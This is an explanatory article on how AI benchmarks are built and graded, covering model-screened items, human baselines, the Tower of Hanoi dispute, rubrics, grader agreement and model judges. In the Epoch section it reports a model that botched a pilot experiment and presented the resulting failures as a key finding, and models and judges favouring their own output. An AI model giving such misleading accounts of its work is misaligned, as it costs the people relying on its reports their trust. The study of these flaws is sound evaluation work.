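The easiest remedy is to publish the survival rate. In the pool example, 11.7% of the items survived, and the model failed 17% of the time on them. Multiplying the two gives 2.0%, close to the true error rate of 2.1%, because the model rarely fails the items that the designer rejected. This works only for the model used for screening, since another model may well fail some of the rejected items. Publishing those items as well lets other people test this, but the items may then end up in training data. *EuroExec* (2026), a test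 of executive judgment, prints some of its rejected questions.

A survival rate also describes only the pool of questions it came from. Models failed about 19% of the questions that contributors tried for Humanity's Last Exam, but the contributors were trying to write questions that models would fail, so we can infer little from this rate about how often models fail questions that people ordinarily ask.

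Screening with models that the designer won't score removes the most direct unfairness. Ovcharov used separate models for screening and scoring, and reported that 67.8% of the questions survived. The screening models then can't be ranked, and they may be the ones readers most want to compare. Older models are easier to leave out of the ranking, but they will let through many items that are trivial for newer models. A panel of models from several developers spreads the penalty among them, though not always evenly. The panel for Humanity's First Exam had two models each from Google and Anthropic and one from OpenAI. None of these methods removes items with wrong answer keys, because every competent model will be marked wrong on them.

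Writing fresh variants after the screening shows which failures were accidents. Kelly and colleagues required a model failure only on the seed of each family. If half of the 99 hard survivors in the pool example were hard only because of a quirk of wording, and the model got their variants right 99.9% of the time, it would score about 91% on the variants, compared with 83% on the seeds. Reporting the two scores separately shows how much of the difficulty was peculiar to the original items. But someone has to write and check all the variants, and the families still cover only subjects on which a model once failed.

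Only an unscreened random sample shows how often the model fails. The booking company can draw one from its past conversations. If the true error rate is about 2%, the company needs roughly 800 answers for a margin of error of one percentage point and 3,200 for half a point. Nearly all of those answers will be correct. The company should report this result next to the screened score and never average the two.

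Whichever of these a designer chooses, someone who hasn't seen the answer key should solve every remaining item. Models' answers can help decide which items to check first. A second study called *Beyond accuracy*, on statistical reasoning, flagged questions that at most one model had answered correctly. A manual check of these found two errors in the answer key of a high-school exam with only 25 multiple-choice questions. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) ranks items by how suspicious the pattern of many models' answers looks, and about 95% of its top 200 were mislabelled. The checker should also review some items that models pass, because correcting only the failures almost always raises the scores.

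### Reading the methods section

The most useful numbers in a methods section are how many candidate items there were and how many were kept. The source of the candidates also matters, because a sample of real requests supports very different conclusions than a collection of viral failures or questions written to win a prize.

A reader should then compare the list of screening models with the list of scored ones, looking for the same names and for earlier models from the same developers. The reader should also check how many times each model tried an item and the rule for keeping it. EuroExec, for instance, kept a question if a model met at most 60% of an expert's checklist, averaged over five attempts, so one unlucky answer was not enough to keep a question. The scores should come from new runs, separate from those used for screening.

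Finally, "expert review" can mean that an expert solved the item or only that one read it. Readers should check how many people solved the item independently and how often their answers matched the key. If the reported failure rate is 10% and reviewers disagreed with 8% of the keys, most of the failures may be due to errors in the key rather than the model's mistakes.

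## Testing people and models under comparable conditions

With a corrected answer key, a designer can show that a model fails an item, but not that people find the item easy. Designers often assume that people do, or check with a few colleagues. A fair comparison needs a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a described group of people on the same items. The designer also has to rule out that the model failed for an unrelated reason, such as a shrunken picture or a limit on the length of its answer.

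### What nine people can show

SimpleBench is a popular test of everyday reasoning, with just over 200 six-option multiple-choice questions about space, time, social situations and verbal tricks. The human score on the SimpleBench website is 83.7%, based on nine participants. According to *SimpleBench* (2026), a page by the browser company Tabbit, the participants were native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics, and each answered 25 random questions.

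Nine people with 25 questions each give 225 answers. If all the answers were independent, the 95% margin of error would be 4.8 percentage points. But some people are better at such questions than others, and nine people are a small sample of that variation. Suppose people's true abilities have a standard deviation of 10 points. The luck of getting 25 particular questions raises the standard deviation of their scores to about 12.3 points. The margin is then 2.306 × 12.3 ÷ √9, or 9.4 points. (The multiplier is 2.306 instead of the usual 1.96 because nine scores give only a rough idea of how much people vary.)

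| Assumption | Margin of error | Range for the human average |
|---|---|---|
| All 225 answers are independent | ±4.8 points | 79% to 89% |
| People's abilities also vary, by 10 points | ±9.4 points | 74% to 93% |

Giving each of the nine people 200 questions would only reduce the wider margin to 7.9 points. Testing more people instead, about 145 with 25 questions each, would reduce it to 2 points.

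With a sample of nine, one careless participant can also lower the average substantially. If eight people score 92% and the ninth answers at random, the average is 83.6%. Nothing suggests that this happened on SimpleBench, but readers couldn't tell from the average alone.

Models have caught up with people. An earlier version of the SimpleBench page listed OpenAI's o1-preview at 41.7%. Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June 2026 with 81.9%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 79.6%, according to a newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko. By September 8, Tabbit had recorded 86.6% for Claude Fable 5.1, 86.5% for GPT-6 Astra Pro and 83.6% for GPT-6 Astra. The SimpleBench team has since struck out its website's claim that people outperform every tested model.

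A sample of nine people was large enough to show that o1-preview was far behind people, but too small to show that people were ahead of Claude Fable 5 or are now behind Fable 5.1, because both models' scores fall inside even the narrower range.

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 position paper by Wei and colleagues that found widespread faults in the human baselines used in AI evaluations. These faults included small or convenience samples, different test items for people and models, and scores with no margin of error.

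### Whom to test and which figure to report

Which people to test depends on the claim. The booking company wants to know whether a model can replace its trained staff, so it should test those staff on its own booking screen. Even a large random sample of adults would be the wrong comparison. But a designer who wants to make a claim about people in general needs to test more than their own colleagues.

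*StateSight* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning about pictures, is a good example of a modest, clearly described human baseline. Thirty adults answered the same 60 items on laptops. They had no time limit and could zoom in, but could not use calculators, AI, internet search, scratch drawings or help from one another. The researchers marked people's answers by the same rules as the models' and counted blanks as wrong. They acknowledge that their convenience sample tests whether the items make sense to people but does not estimate the ability of a population.

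The human score in *PhysElite* (2026), a set of olympiad physics problems, is hard to interpret because it combines two kinds of data. Students got 48.5% of the answers right overall. For some problems, the researchers used first attempts from students' training archives. For the rest, fifteen other students worked alone with a calculator but no books, and had 45 minutes per problem. A difference in scores between two topics could therefore come from the physics, the students or the conditions.

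Pay affects how hard people try, and a bonus for correct answers gives them a reason not to rush. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, for instance, describes paying participants about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each puzzle solved.

Even with the same people and the same answers, the human score can vary widely depending on how the answers are scored. Suppose nine people answer the same 25 questions, each has an 84% chance of getting any question right, and their mistakes are independent.

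| Human figure | Score |
|---|---|
| Average person | 84% |
| Highest scorer of the nine | about 94% |
| Majority vote | 99% |
| Questions that at least one person gets right | almost 100% |
| Questions that all nine get right | 21% |

In this example, the highest scorer beat the others only by luck. Real people tend to fall for the same trick questions, so a majority vote among them would raise the score less than it does here. Still, a designer should compare a model's pass@1 with the average person's score, and its pass@k with the share of questions that at least one person solves. For example, the leaderboard for the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles lists people at 100%, while *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* argues that about 53% is the appropriate figure.

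Some designers don't measure a human baseline and instead admit only items that people can solve. Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) kept a visual question in *HumanSightBench* only if three annotators independently got it right. This is a good check on the wording and the answer key, but it doesn't mean people would score 100%. Suppose people get half of the candidate items right 98% of the time and the other half 80% of the time. This rule would admit 94% of the easier items and 51% of the harder ones, and a new group of people would average about 92% on the resulting test.

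Su and colleagues also removed questions that models had mastered. Selecting questions that people get right and models get wrong widens the gap by raising human scores and lowering model scores, so a new group of people should answer the final set before anyone reports the size of that gap.

### Estimating how the whole world would do

Nobody can test a random sample of humanity on every benchmark, so Romero and colleagues try to estimate how such a sample would score from existing human data. They use school tests, reasoning tests and the items from Zhou and colleagues' reliability study, for which they know what share of some group answered each item correctly.

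A language model first rates how much of each ability an item requires. These ratings, called demand levels, run from 0 to 5 or more on 18 scales, such as attention, knowledge and metacognition. Another prompt then describes the people who took the test and gives their success rate on the item. The language model estimates what the rate would be for the world population, taking into account age, education, forgetting, health and language.

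The researchers convert that estimate, p, into a difficulty level:

L = −log_B(p)

With a base B of 10, an item that 10% of people worldwide can solve is at level 1, and one that 1% can solve is at level 2. Each further level divides this share by B.

To check the extrapolation, the researchers gave language models the success rate of one subgroup, such as younger participants, and had them predict the rate for everyone who took the test. On ICAR, a public set of reasoning tests, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 for the subgroup's unadjusted rate.

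The adjustment did not help on TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science. Its predictions were off by 12 to 16 points, and their correlation with the true rates was only about 0.5 to 0.7. The subgroups' unadjusted rates had a correlation of about 0.83, so they were better for ranking items by difficulty. Both checks were also easier than the real task, because the subgroup was always part of the group to predict, whereas most of the world's population never took any of these tests.

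The more convincing result is that the same demand level can mean very different things on different scales. The original scales assumed a base of 10 for every ability, but Romero and colleagues estimate about 17 for attention and 5.1 for knowledge. Going up two levels would therefore cut the share of people who succeed by a factor of 289 for attention, but only 26 for knowledge. For comprehension the base was close to 1, so items with higher ratings were barely harder for people. On the social cognition scale, items with higher ratings were easier, probably because the scale had few items at the higher levels. Such estimates can help a designer find scales that need correcting, but they can't yet replace a human baseline.

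### Lacking an ability or failing to show it

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. A pupil who knows how to solve a problem but misreads the question has the competence but performs badly. People who test language models make the same distinction when they talk about elicitation, which means choosing the prompt, tools, reasoning budget and settings to draw out a model's best performance. A model that repeatedly succeeds on items it can't guess or recall has the ability under those conditions, but a model that fails might still show the ability under other conditions.

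Refusals are the clearest example of how test conditions can change a model's score. Vals AI, a testing company, ran Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Anthropic's safeguards made the model refuse many of them. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai, reports a score of 93.18% when an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, retried the refused questions, and 55.56% when refusals counted as wrong.

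Neither score measures how much science Fable 5 knows. The difference between them implies that it refused at least 38% of the questions, and therefore that it answered at least 89% of the others correctly (55.56 ÷ 62.38). The 55.56% is the relevant score for a user who needs answers from Fable 5 alone, while a researcher studying its knowledge should report the refusal rate and the accuracy on answered questions separately.

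The standard prompt for SimpleBench, given on the test's page by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes the model as an expert reasoner that always picks the most realistic answer. This hint helps on a test with trick questions, so a fair human baseline would give people the same hint.

A prompt can also supply the ability that the test is meant to measure. If the booking company adds "check whether the customer has changed their mind", and accuracy rises from 94% to 99%, the model can follow changes but sometimes doesn't look for them. The company can keep the reminder in its product, but a designer measuring whether models notice changes unprompted should report the 94%.

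Trying many prompts and reporting only the best result inflates the score. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of getting each of 100 items right, whatever the prompt. The best of 20 prompts will score about 87% or 88% by luck. The tester should choose the prompt on one set of items and report the score on another.

More time to reason can change which items a model solves as well as how many. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) compares models' results with students' nationwide error rates on the mathematics section of South Korea's university entrance exam. Extra reasoning helped some models on the hardest problems but sometimes made results worse elsewhere. A tester who tries only one reasoning setting may mistake its effect for a weakness of the model. It is worth testing at least the product's normal setting and the highest one available.

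If software shrinks a photograph from 4,000 pixels wide to 1,000, lettering 20 pixels high shrinks to 5, and nobody could read it. Su and colleagues tested some models on the original images and others on resized ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.6% with the originals and Qwen-3.8-Max scored 63.9% with resized images, but the researchers warn that such results compare combinations of model and image setting. An easy check is to show people the exact image the model receives. If they can't answer from that image either, the item doesn't test the model's perception.

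Multiple-choice options help people who don't know the answer. If 60% of people can solve a problem and the rest guess at random among five options, about 68% will get it right. A model that has to write the answer gets no such help. *KCSAT-ML* changed some questions from multiple choice to written answers for the models, so it treats the human error rates as a guide to relative difficulty, not as a baseline measured under the same conditions.

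### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known argument over whether models lacked an ability or had it but failed to show it began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking*. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The researchers used puzzles because they could raise the difficulty one step at a time and have a computer check every move.

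One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves. The others involved swapping checkers, restacking blocks and ferrying people across a river. The researchers allowed up to 64,000 tokens per answer and analysed 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size.

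Models without long reasoning did as well as reasoning models or better on the smallest puzzles, while reasoning models did better on medium ones. On larger puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to almost zero. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write less, though they had plenty of tokens left. Putting a correct algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models might face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

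In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) argued that the design of the test caused the collapse. One objection was that the list of moves becomes too long to write, at Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Chance of no mistake at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
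| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% |

The 64,000-token limit explains the failures at 13 or more disks, where the list of moves doesn't fit, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped those sizes from a revised version of their paper. The limit can't explain failures at eight disks, where the list takes up only 4% of it. Lawsen accepts that accuracy collapses well before the limit and suggests that models chose to stop early. One model wrote that it was stopping "to avoid making this too long".

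Individual moves seem to have become less reliable as the puzzle grew. A model with a small, constant error rate would also seem to collapse, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves (last column of the table), but that explanation doesn't fit the results. Shojaee and colleagues report that the first mistake with eight disks typically came at around move 40. A model that errs once in 40 moves would finish a five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, only 46% of the time (0.975^31), whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always finished it. Claude also made its first mistake earlier with 12 disks than with 10.

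Changing the test one condition at a time rules out some of the simpler explanations:

| Possible cause of failure | Change to the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The full list is too long | Request a few moves at a time | Gemini 2.5 Pro still struggled at about eight disks |
| The model doesn't know the method | Request a program that prints the moves | Several models wrote a correct one for 15 disks |
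| The model can't work out the method while solving | Put the algorithm in the prompt | Almost no improvement |
| Random token choices cause slips | Turn randomness off | DeepSeek-R1 collapsed at eight disks instead of nine |

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) reran the test, asking for a few moves at a time. They ran each puzzle size ten times, so even ten failures would be consistent with a true success rate of up to 26%. When two copies of the model worked together, the pair did worse and often moved disks back and forth without finishing.

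The program came from Lawsen, who ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues reply that standard solutions to these puzzles are probably in the training data, so writing one reveals little about reasoning. Both sides have a point, because a model that writes the program knows the method but may still be unable to carry it out reliably by hand, as when it loses track after 40 moves. For a company whose product can run code, the ability to write the program is what matters.

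The river puzzle had a worse flaw because some cases were impossible to solve. Several actors and their agents have to cross in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. A boat that holds three people cannot get six or more pairs across under these rules, but the original study counted every answer to such cases as a failure. In the revised version, Shojaee and colleagues kept only puzzles with fewer than six pairs and pointed out that most models already failed with three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

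Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble when the boat held two people, or when it held four, even with 100 pairs. It did badly with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The success with 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds, because the 197 crossings can repeat one simple routine. Two pairs cross, then one pair rows back to fetch the next, so no actor is ever separated from their agent. The number of moves is therefore a poor way to compare the difficulty of different puzzles.

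Lawsen also found that the block puzzle's instructions didn't match its marking. The prompt required the shortest solution, which is very hard to find in general, but the marker accepted any valid one. A model that followed the instructions may have put effort into finding the shortest solution for no extra credit.

The evidence still shows that reasoning models of early and mid-2025 struggled with careful execution. They lost track of the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, well within their output limits and even when they had to give only a few moves at a time. The evidence does not establish a fundamental barrier, because the models did not collapse on every long puzzle and could often write a program for the one they failed. All of these models are long out of date.

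The study also didn't show that people would do better, since it compared models only with one another. A fair human baseline would have people write out 255 moves with no disks or board to look at. Many would probably make a mistake, but few observers would conclude from this that those people can't reason.

### Unequal aids and practice

Testers who worry about underestimating models can easily overcorrect. The 65.6% that Su and colleagues report for GPT-6 Astra is a pass@3 score, which counts an item as solved if any of three tries succeeds. The model's average on a single try could therefore be anywhere from 30% to 65.6%. It would be 30% if every item were equally hard for the model, since 1 − 0.7³ is about 66%. For people, by contrast, an item entered the test only if all three independent attempts succeeded. The model failed about a third of the items despite having three tries at each,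 which is convincing evidence that it has weaknesses, but the comparison doesn't measure the size of the gap with people.

Participants in *StateSight* could not make scratch drawings, whereas a model that writes out its reasoning can store intermediate results in its text and refer back to them. Whether to allow people scratch paper depends on the claim being tested. Researchers might forbid it when testing mental imagery, but they should let people take notes when testing whether people or models solve spatial problems better.

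Practice can give people an advantage over the model. Suppose people get five practice items with feedback, then score 95%, while a model that starts without examples scores 85%. The people may have learned during practice that "next Friday" means the Friday of the following week, while the model had to guess. The tester can put the same five items, with their answers and explanations, in the prompt. If the model's score rises to 94%, most of the gap came from the difference in instructions. If it stays at 85%, the tester has much better evidence of a weakness.

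Conditions can be comparable without being identical. A person needs a screen and breaks, which a model doesn't. A tester also can't equalise the years of schooling behind a person's answers and the training data behind a model's. When it is unclear what to allow, it is better to run the test both ways, for example with and without a calculator for both groups, than to pick one arrangement and treat it as fair.

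### Conditions to report

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, requires developers to describe the people in a human baseline, how they recruited them, what resources they had and how their test differed from the model's. Developers with no human baseline have to explain why. A fuller list for any comparison between people and models would include:

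| Condition | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Test-taker | Number, background, recruitment and pay | Exact version and test date |
| Instructions | Full wording, plus any help with unclear questions | Full prompt, and how many prompts the tester tried |
| Practice | Examples, feedback and experience with similar tests | Examples in the prompt and known training on similar items |
| Time | Time limit and time taken | Reasoning setting and output limit |
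| Aids | Calculator, notes, search and help from others | Code, search and other models |
| Images | Size on screen and whether people could zoom | Resolution after any resizing |
| Answer format | Options or written answers | The same, or the reason for a difference |
| Attempts | Number, and whether the score is an average, a best score or a majority vote | Number, and whether the score is pass@1, pass@k or pass^k |
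| Missing answers | Blanks, dropouts and excluded participants | Refusals, cut-off answers and technical failures |
| Uncertainty | A margin that allows for differences between people | A margin that allows for related items |

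## Grading abilities that have no answer key

Even when people and models work under the same conditions, someone has to mark their answers. Marking is easy when the task is to move a customer's booking from seven to eight. But suppose the booking company also wants a model to read each week's customer messages and write the manager a short note on what to act on. One good note might open with three complaints about a blocked wheelchair ramp, and another with a run of cancellations from one hotel. A grader can't decide which is better by checking them against a stored answer. Judging the design of a chart, the originality of an idea or the choice of which experiment to run raises the same problem.

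Testers grade such work in four main ways.

| Method | What happens | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric | An expert checks the work against a list of requirements | The list captures what makes the work good |
| Blind pairwise comparison | A grader picks the better of two pieces without knowing who made them | Graders prefer the work that is actually better |
| Model as judge | A language model does the grading | The model recognises quality about as well as a person does |
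| Outcome | The tester waits to see whether a forecast comes true or an experiment replicates | Good judgment affects results enough to stand out from luck |

### Rubrics

A rubric splits quality into requirements that a grader can check one at a time. Two managers who disagree about whether a note is "insightful" can usually agree on whether it mentions the ramp.

The total score can still mislead. Suppose the rubric for the weekly note has ten equally weighted requirements. Nine concern length, spelling, tone and accurate quotation, and the tenth is that the note puts the ramp first. A note that meets the first nine but never mentions the ramp scores 90%, yet the manager learns nothing useful from it. To catch this, graders can write down, before they open the rubric, whether they would accept the note as it stands. If they keep rejecting notes that score 90%, the weights are wrong or the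 rubric is missing a requirement. The company can then fail any note that doesn't put the ramp first.

Originality is harder to fit into a rubric. The rubric's writer lists the good answers they have thought of, so a note gets no credit for describing a pattern they missed. Graders can award points for unlisted merits, but that brings back the arguments the rubric was supposed to prevent.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

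Epoch AI has used rubrics to test whether models could do its staff's jobs. It had earlier argued for subjectively judging how well AI does tasks that people do regularly, because benchmarks were all running into the same bottlenecks. One of its researchers, Anson Ho, then tried to have models do his own job, and they failed every task.

A larger round followed in October 2026. Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got about as much background as a new employee would get, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt with no help. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead. On average they met 65% of the requirements Epoch would apply to an employee, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye,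 2026).

A score of 65% doesn't mean the models did 65% of the job. Hong and colleagues note that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of this work, and that the models may have met mainly the easier requirements. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, so its conclusion was worthless even though the code ran.

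In November, Hong (2026) reported on newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Graded by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The best result was in analysing a data centre, where two Claude models reached contractor level.

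Hong also found that in research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They preferred their own output to better work by people. These faults probably reinforce one another, since a model that overrates its first draft is less likely to revise it. Most tests with an answer key would miss all of them, because they give full marks for the right answer even when it comes from a reused method or a lucky first attempt.

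In these results, two models with nearly the same overall score did very different work, so that score was a poor guide to this kind of task. In the October round, models did best at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis and worst at interpreting results or designing an informative experiment. Mollick (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the unevenness of the newest models no longer consists of simple errors or hallucinations, which makes it harder to describe.

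The 17-point gap is the less certain result because it comes from a small, in-house set of tasks. Suppose the November averages cover 11 tasks, as in October, and the difference between the two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points. The 95% margin on the average difference is then 2.23 × 20 ÷ √11, or about 13 points, so the gap is statistically significant. With a standard deviation of 30 points, the margin is 20 points and the gap could be luck. Single attempts at long, open-ended tasks can easily vary that much.

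The finding that no model met the standard is more reliable, because the result was the same for every model. But a model that fails 11 tasks out of 11 could succeed at up to 24% of similar ones. Epoch also dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Dropping it makes sense for a test meant to track remaining weaknesses, but it lowers the average. If the chart had been a twelfth task with a score of 100%, an average of 65% would have become 68%.

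The standard is also Epoch's own. Epoch's designers like clean, simple charts, and Fable 5.1 lost marks for a cluttered one even though it had seen many examples of the house style. Another organisation might have liked the chart better. People's first drafts get sent back too, so a useful human baseline would be new employees' scores on a single attempt with no feedback.

### METR's hard-to-score tasks

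METR's November report had similar findings. Kinniment and colleagues found that the best public models have an even chance of finishing tasks with checkable answers that take skilled people up to 27 hours, and that models usually match or beat the people METR tested at coding and optimisation. Models are also improving on hard-to-score tasks, but from a lower level. In these tasks, models designed no evaluations that METR's staff found useful, and they scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist cited by Newsroom America, welcomed the move to more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

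Both tasks test judgment, but designing an evaluation requires a model to come up with good ideas, while scoring an argument requires it to recognise them. A model that is weak at recognising good ideas can't make up for being weak at coming up with them by producing a hundred and keeping the best.

How bad the first result is depends on how often METR's staff would find a colleague's proposal useful. If they would find only one in 20 useful, there would still be a 60% chance (0.95^10) that they would reject ten proposals in a row from a model as good as their colleagues. The second result depends on the reference scores, because philosophers disagree about arguments and no grader can match them all.

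METR and Epoch AI both study AI, and both judged work like their own, so their agreement is decent evidence about AI research but weaker evidence about judgment in law or management. Epoch reached a compatible conclusion from benchmark trends, finding that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It warned that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much.

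### Blind pairwise comparison

People often find it easier to say which of two notes is better than to score either one. In a pairwise comparison, the grader sees both without knowing who wrote them, and the tester reports how often each author wins.

Expert grading is slow when the work is substantial. One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work* describes a comparison where experts spent about an hour per question grading work by other experts and by AI. The human work won narrowly. The AI lost mainly because of poor formatting and failure to follow instructions exactly, and less often because of factual errors. A developer could therefore raise the AI's win rate considerably by improving its formatting, without improving its judgment.

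Graders can also overlook a wrong conclusion when the writing is polished, as they did in the consulting experiment. A tester can check for this by including a few well-written notes that miss the main point. If graders prefer them to plain notes that get it right, the win rate is measuring style.

Blinding may also fail, because experienced graders often recognise a model's phrasing. After each choice, the tester can ask graders which note they think came from the model. If they guess correctly far more than half the time, some may be choosing a note because they think AI did or didn't write it.

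A win rate is also only relative, so one note can win even if both are useless. A 50% win rate can mean that the notes are equally good, or that half of the managers strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other. The difference matters a great deal if the company has only one manager. Small samples add uncertainty. With 60 wins in 100 comparisons, the margin of error is almost 10 points, so the true rate could be barely above 50%.

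The Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, avoids the first of these problems by comparing each result with a paid professional's work and judging whether a client would accept it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that AI matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the test was released and on 15.8% less than eight months later, with Claude Fable 5.

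Among these projects, models succeeded no less often on the ones that took professionals longer, so METR's method of describing a model by the length of task it can do fits mixed work like this poorly. Models took minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

### Measuring whether graders agree

All of these methods rely on people's opinions, so a tester should have at least two people grade some of the same work independently. The obvious measure is raw agreement, the share of cases in which the graders give the same verdict, but it can be very high even when their verdicts are unrelated.

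Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the graders would match if each kept their own pass rate but assigned passes at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Suppose two managers grade the same 100 notes as pass or fail. The table shows two possible results.

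| | Almost everything passes | Half of the notes pass |
|---|---|---|
| Both managers pass the note | 90 | 45 |
| Only the first passes it | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second passes it | 5 | 5 |
| Both fail it | 0 | 45 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 90.5% | 50% |
| Kappa | −0.05 | 0.80 |

In the first column, each manager passes 95 notes, so chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) ÷ 0.095, which is about −0.05. The managers each rejected five notes, but never the same one. If the company wants the test to find bad notes, these grades are no help, even though the managers agreed on 90% of the notes.

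Kappa has a weakness too, because it depends on how common bad work is. Suppose each manager catches 80% of bad notes and wrongly fails 3% of good ones, independently of the other. If 2% of the notes are bad, raw agreement is 94% and kappa is 0.27. If half are bad, raw agreement drops to 81% but kappa rises to 0.61, although the managers are as good as before. A tester should publish the four counts along with kappa, and include enough weak work in the sample to see whether graders agree about it.

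A low kappa may mean that the managers read the instructions differently. If so, it should rise after they discuss a few examples and grade a new batch. If it stays low, they may want different things from a note. It is then better to report each manager's verdicts separately, because an average would not represent any manager's view. A high kappa shows only that the graders agree, and they may agree because they all mistake good prose for a good note.

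### Models as judges

Human grading is expensive. Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) note in *Metric Match* that an expert oncologist's labels cost up to $500 an hour. A language model can grade thousands of answers for much less, but it may favour its own answers (self-preference), longer answers, or whichever answer it sees first.

A model's bias towards its own work is easy to confuse with a difference in quality. Suppose model A compares 200 of its own notes with model B's and picks its own 70% of the time. Its notes may just be better. But if people choose A's notes in only 55% of the same pairs, the tester has to explain the other 15 points, and can do so by having model B judge the same pairs. If B picks A's notes only 40% of the time, each model favours its own work more than people do. In Epoch's result, the models preferred their own output even where the human work was better,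 so quality doesn't explain that preference.

To test whether a judge favors length, someone can pad 50 notes with sentences that add nothing and have the judge compare each with its original. A good judge should mostly prefer the originals. Unell and colleagues mention that AlpacaEval, a benchmark graded by a model, adjusts statistically for length. That can overcorrect, since some answers are longer because they contain more of what the reader needs. The order effect is the simplest to handle. The tester runs every comparison a second time with the order reversed and counts it as a tie if the verdict changes.

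The Remote Labor Index shows that a judge can go wrong even after passing a check. The Center for AI Safety built an agent that opened both pieces of work in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers set the agent's threshold so that its acceptance rate on four earlier models matched the human rate of 3.3%, then ran it on two newer models.

| | People accepted | Judge accepted |
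|---|---|---|
| Earlier models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

At these rates, people accepted 15 of GPT-5.5's results on the test's 240 projects and the judge accepted 43, so at least 28 of the judge's acceptances were wrong. Raw agreement could have been as high as 88%, because people and the judge both rejected most of the work, but kappa could not have been above 0.47.

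The researchers' explanation is that judging this work takes the same computer skills that the models lack. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and malformed. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D file to notice the flaws. The same problem probably affects judgment in general, and METR's result on philosophical arguments is a reason not to use models to grade such arguments.

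The judge nonetheless ranked the models almost as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. It could be useful for tracking which model is ahead, but not for telling a client how often the work is acceptable. A tester shouldn't rely on rank correlation alone, because a judge that scores every note two points higher than people do would still have a perfect rank correlation.

### Checking a judge against people

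The standard check is to have people grade a random subset of the answers and compare their grades with the judge's. The difference can also be used to correct the judge's score. Suppose a judge passes 18% of 1,000 notes. People grade a random 100 of the 1,000 and pass 10, while the judge passes 20 of the same 100. The judge's pass rate on that sample is 10 points too high, and subtracting 10 points from 18% gives a corrected pass rate of 8%.

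How much the judge helps depends on how often it disagrees with people. If the two disagree on 12 of the 100 notes, the margin on the corrected rate is about 7 points. The 100 human grades alone would have given a pass rate of 10% with a margin of about 6 points, so using the judge makes the estimate slightly less precise. If they disagree on only four notes, all of which the judge wrongly passed, the margin falls to about 4.4 points, and the estimate is more precise than one from the human grades alone.

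Unell and colleagues propose a way to estimate a model judge's reliability with fewer human grades. Several other models first grade all the answers. A computer then draws 20 random subsets of the answers and measures how well the judge agrees with the other models on each. People grade only the subset where that agreement is closest to the agreement on the full set. Compared with grading a random subset, this reduced the average error in the reliability estimate by 18.7% and the number of human grades needed by 32.5%.

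The method assumes that a subset typical of how models agree with each other is also typical of how the judge agrees with people. That held well enough on the 15 datasets tested. It is less certain for abilities like taste, where models may share a preference that people don't have. A company using the method could also grade a small random subset, at least the first time.

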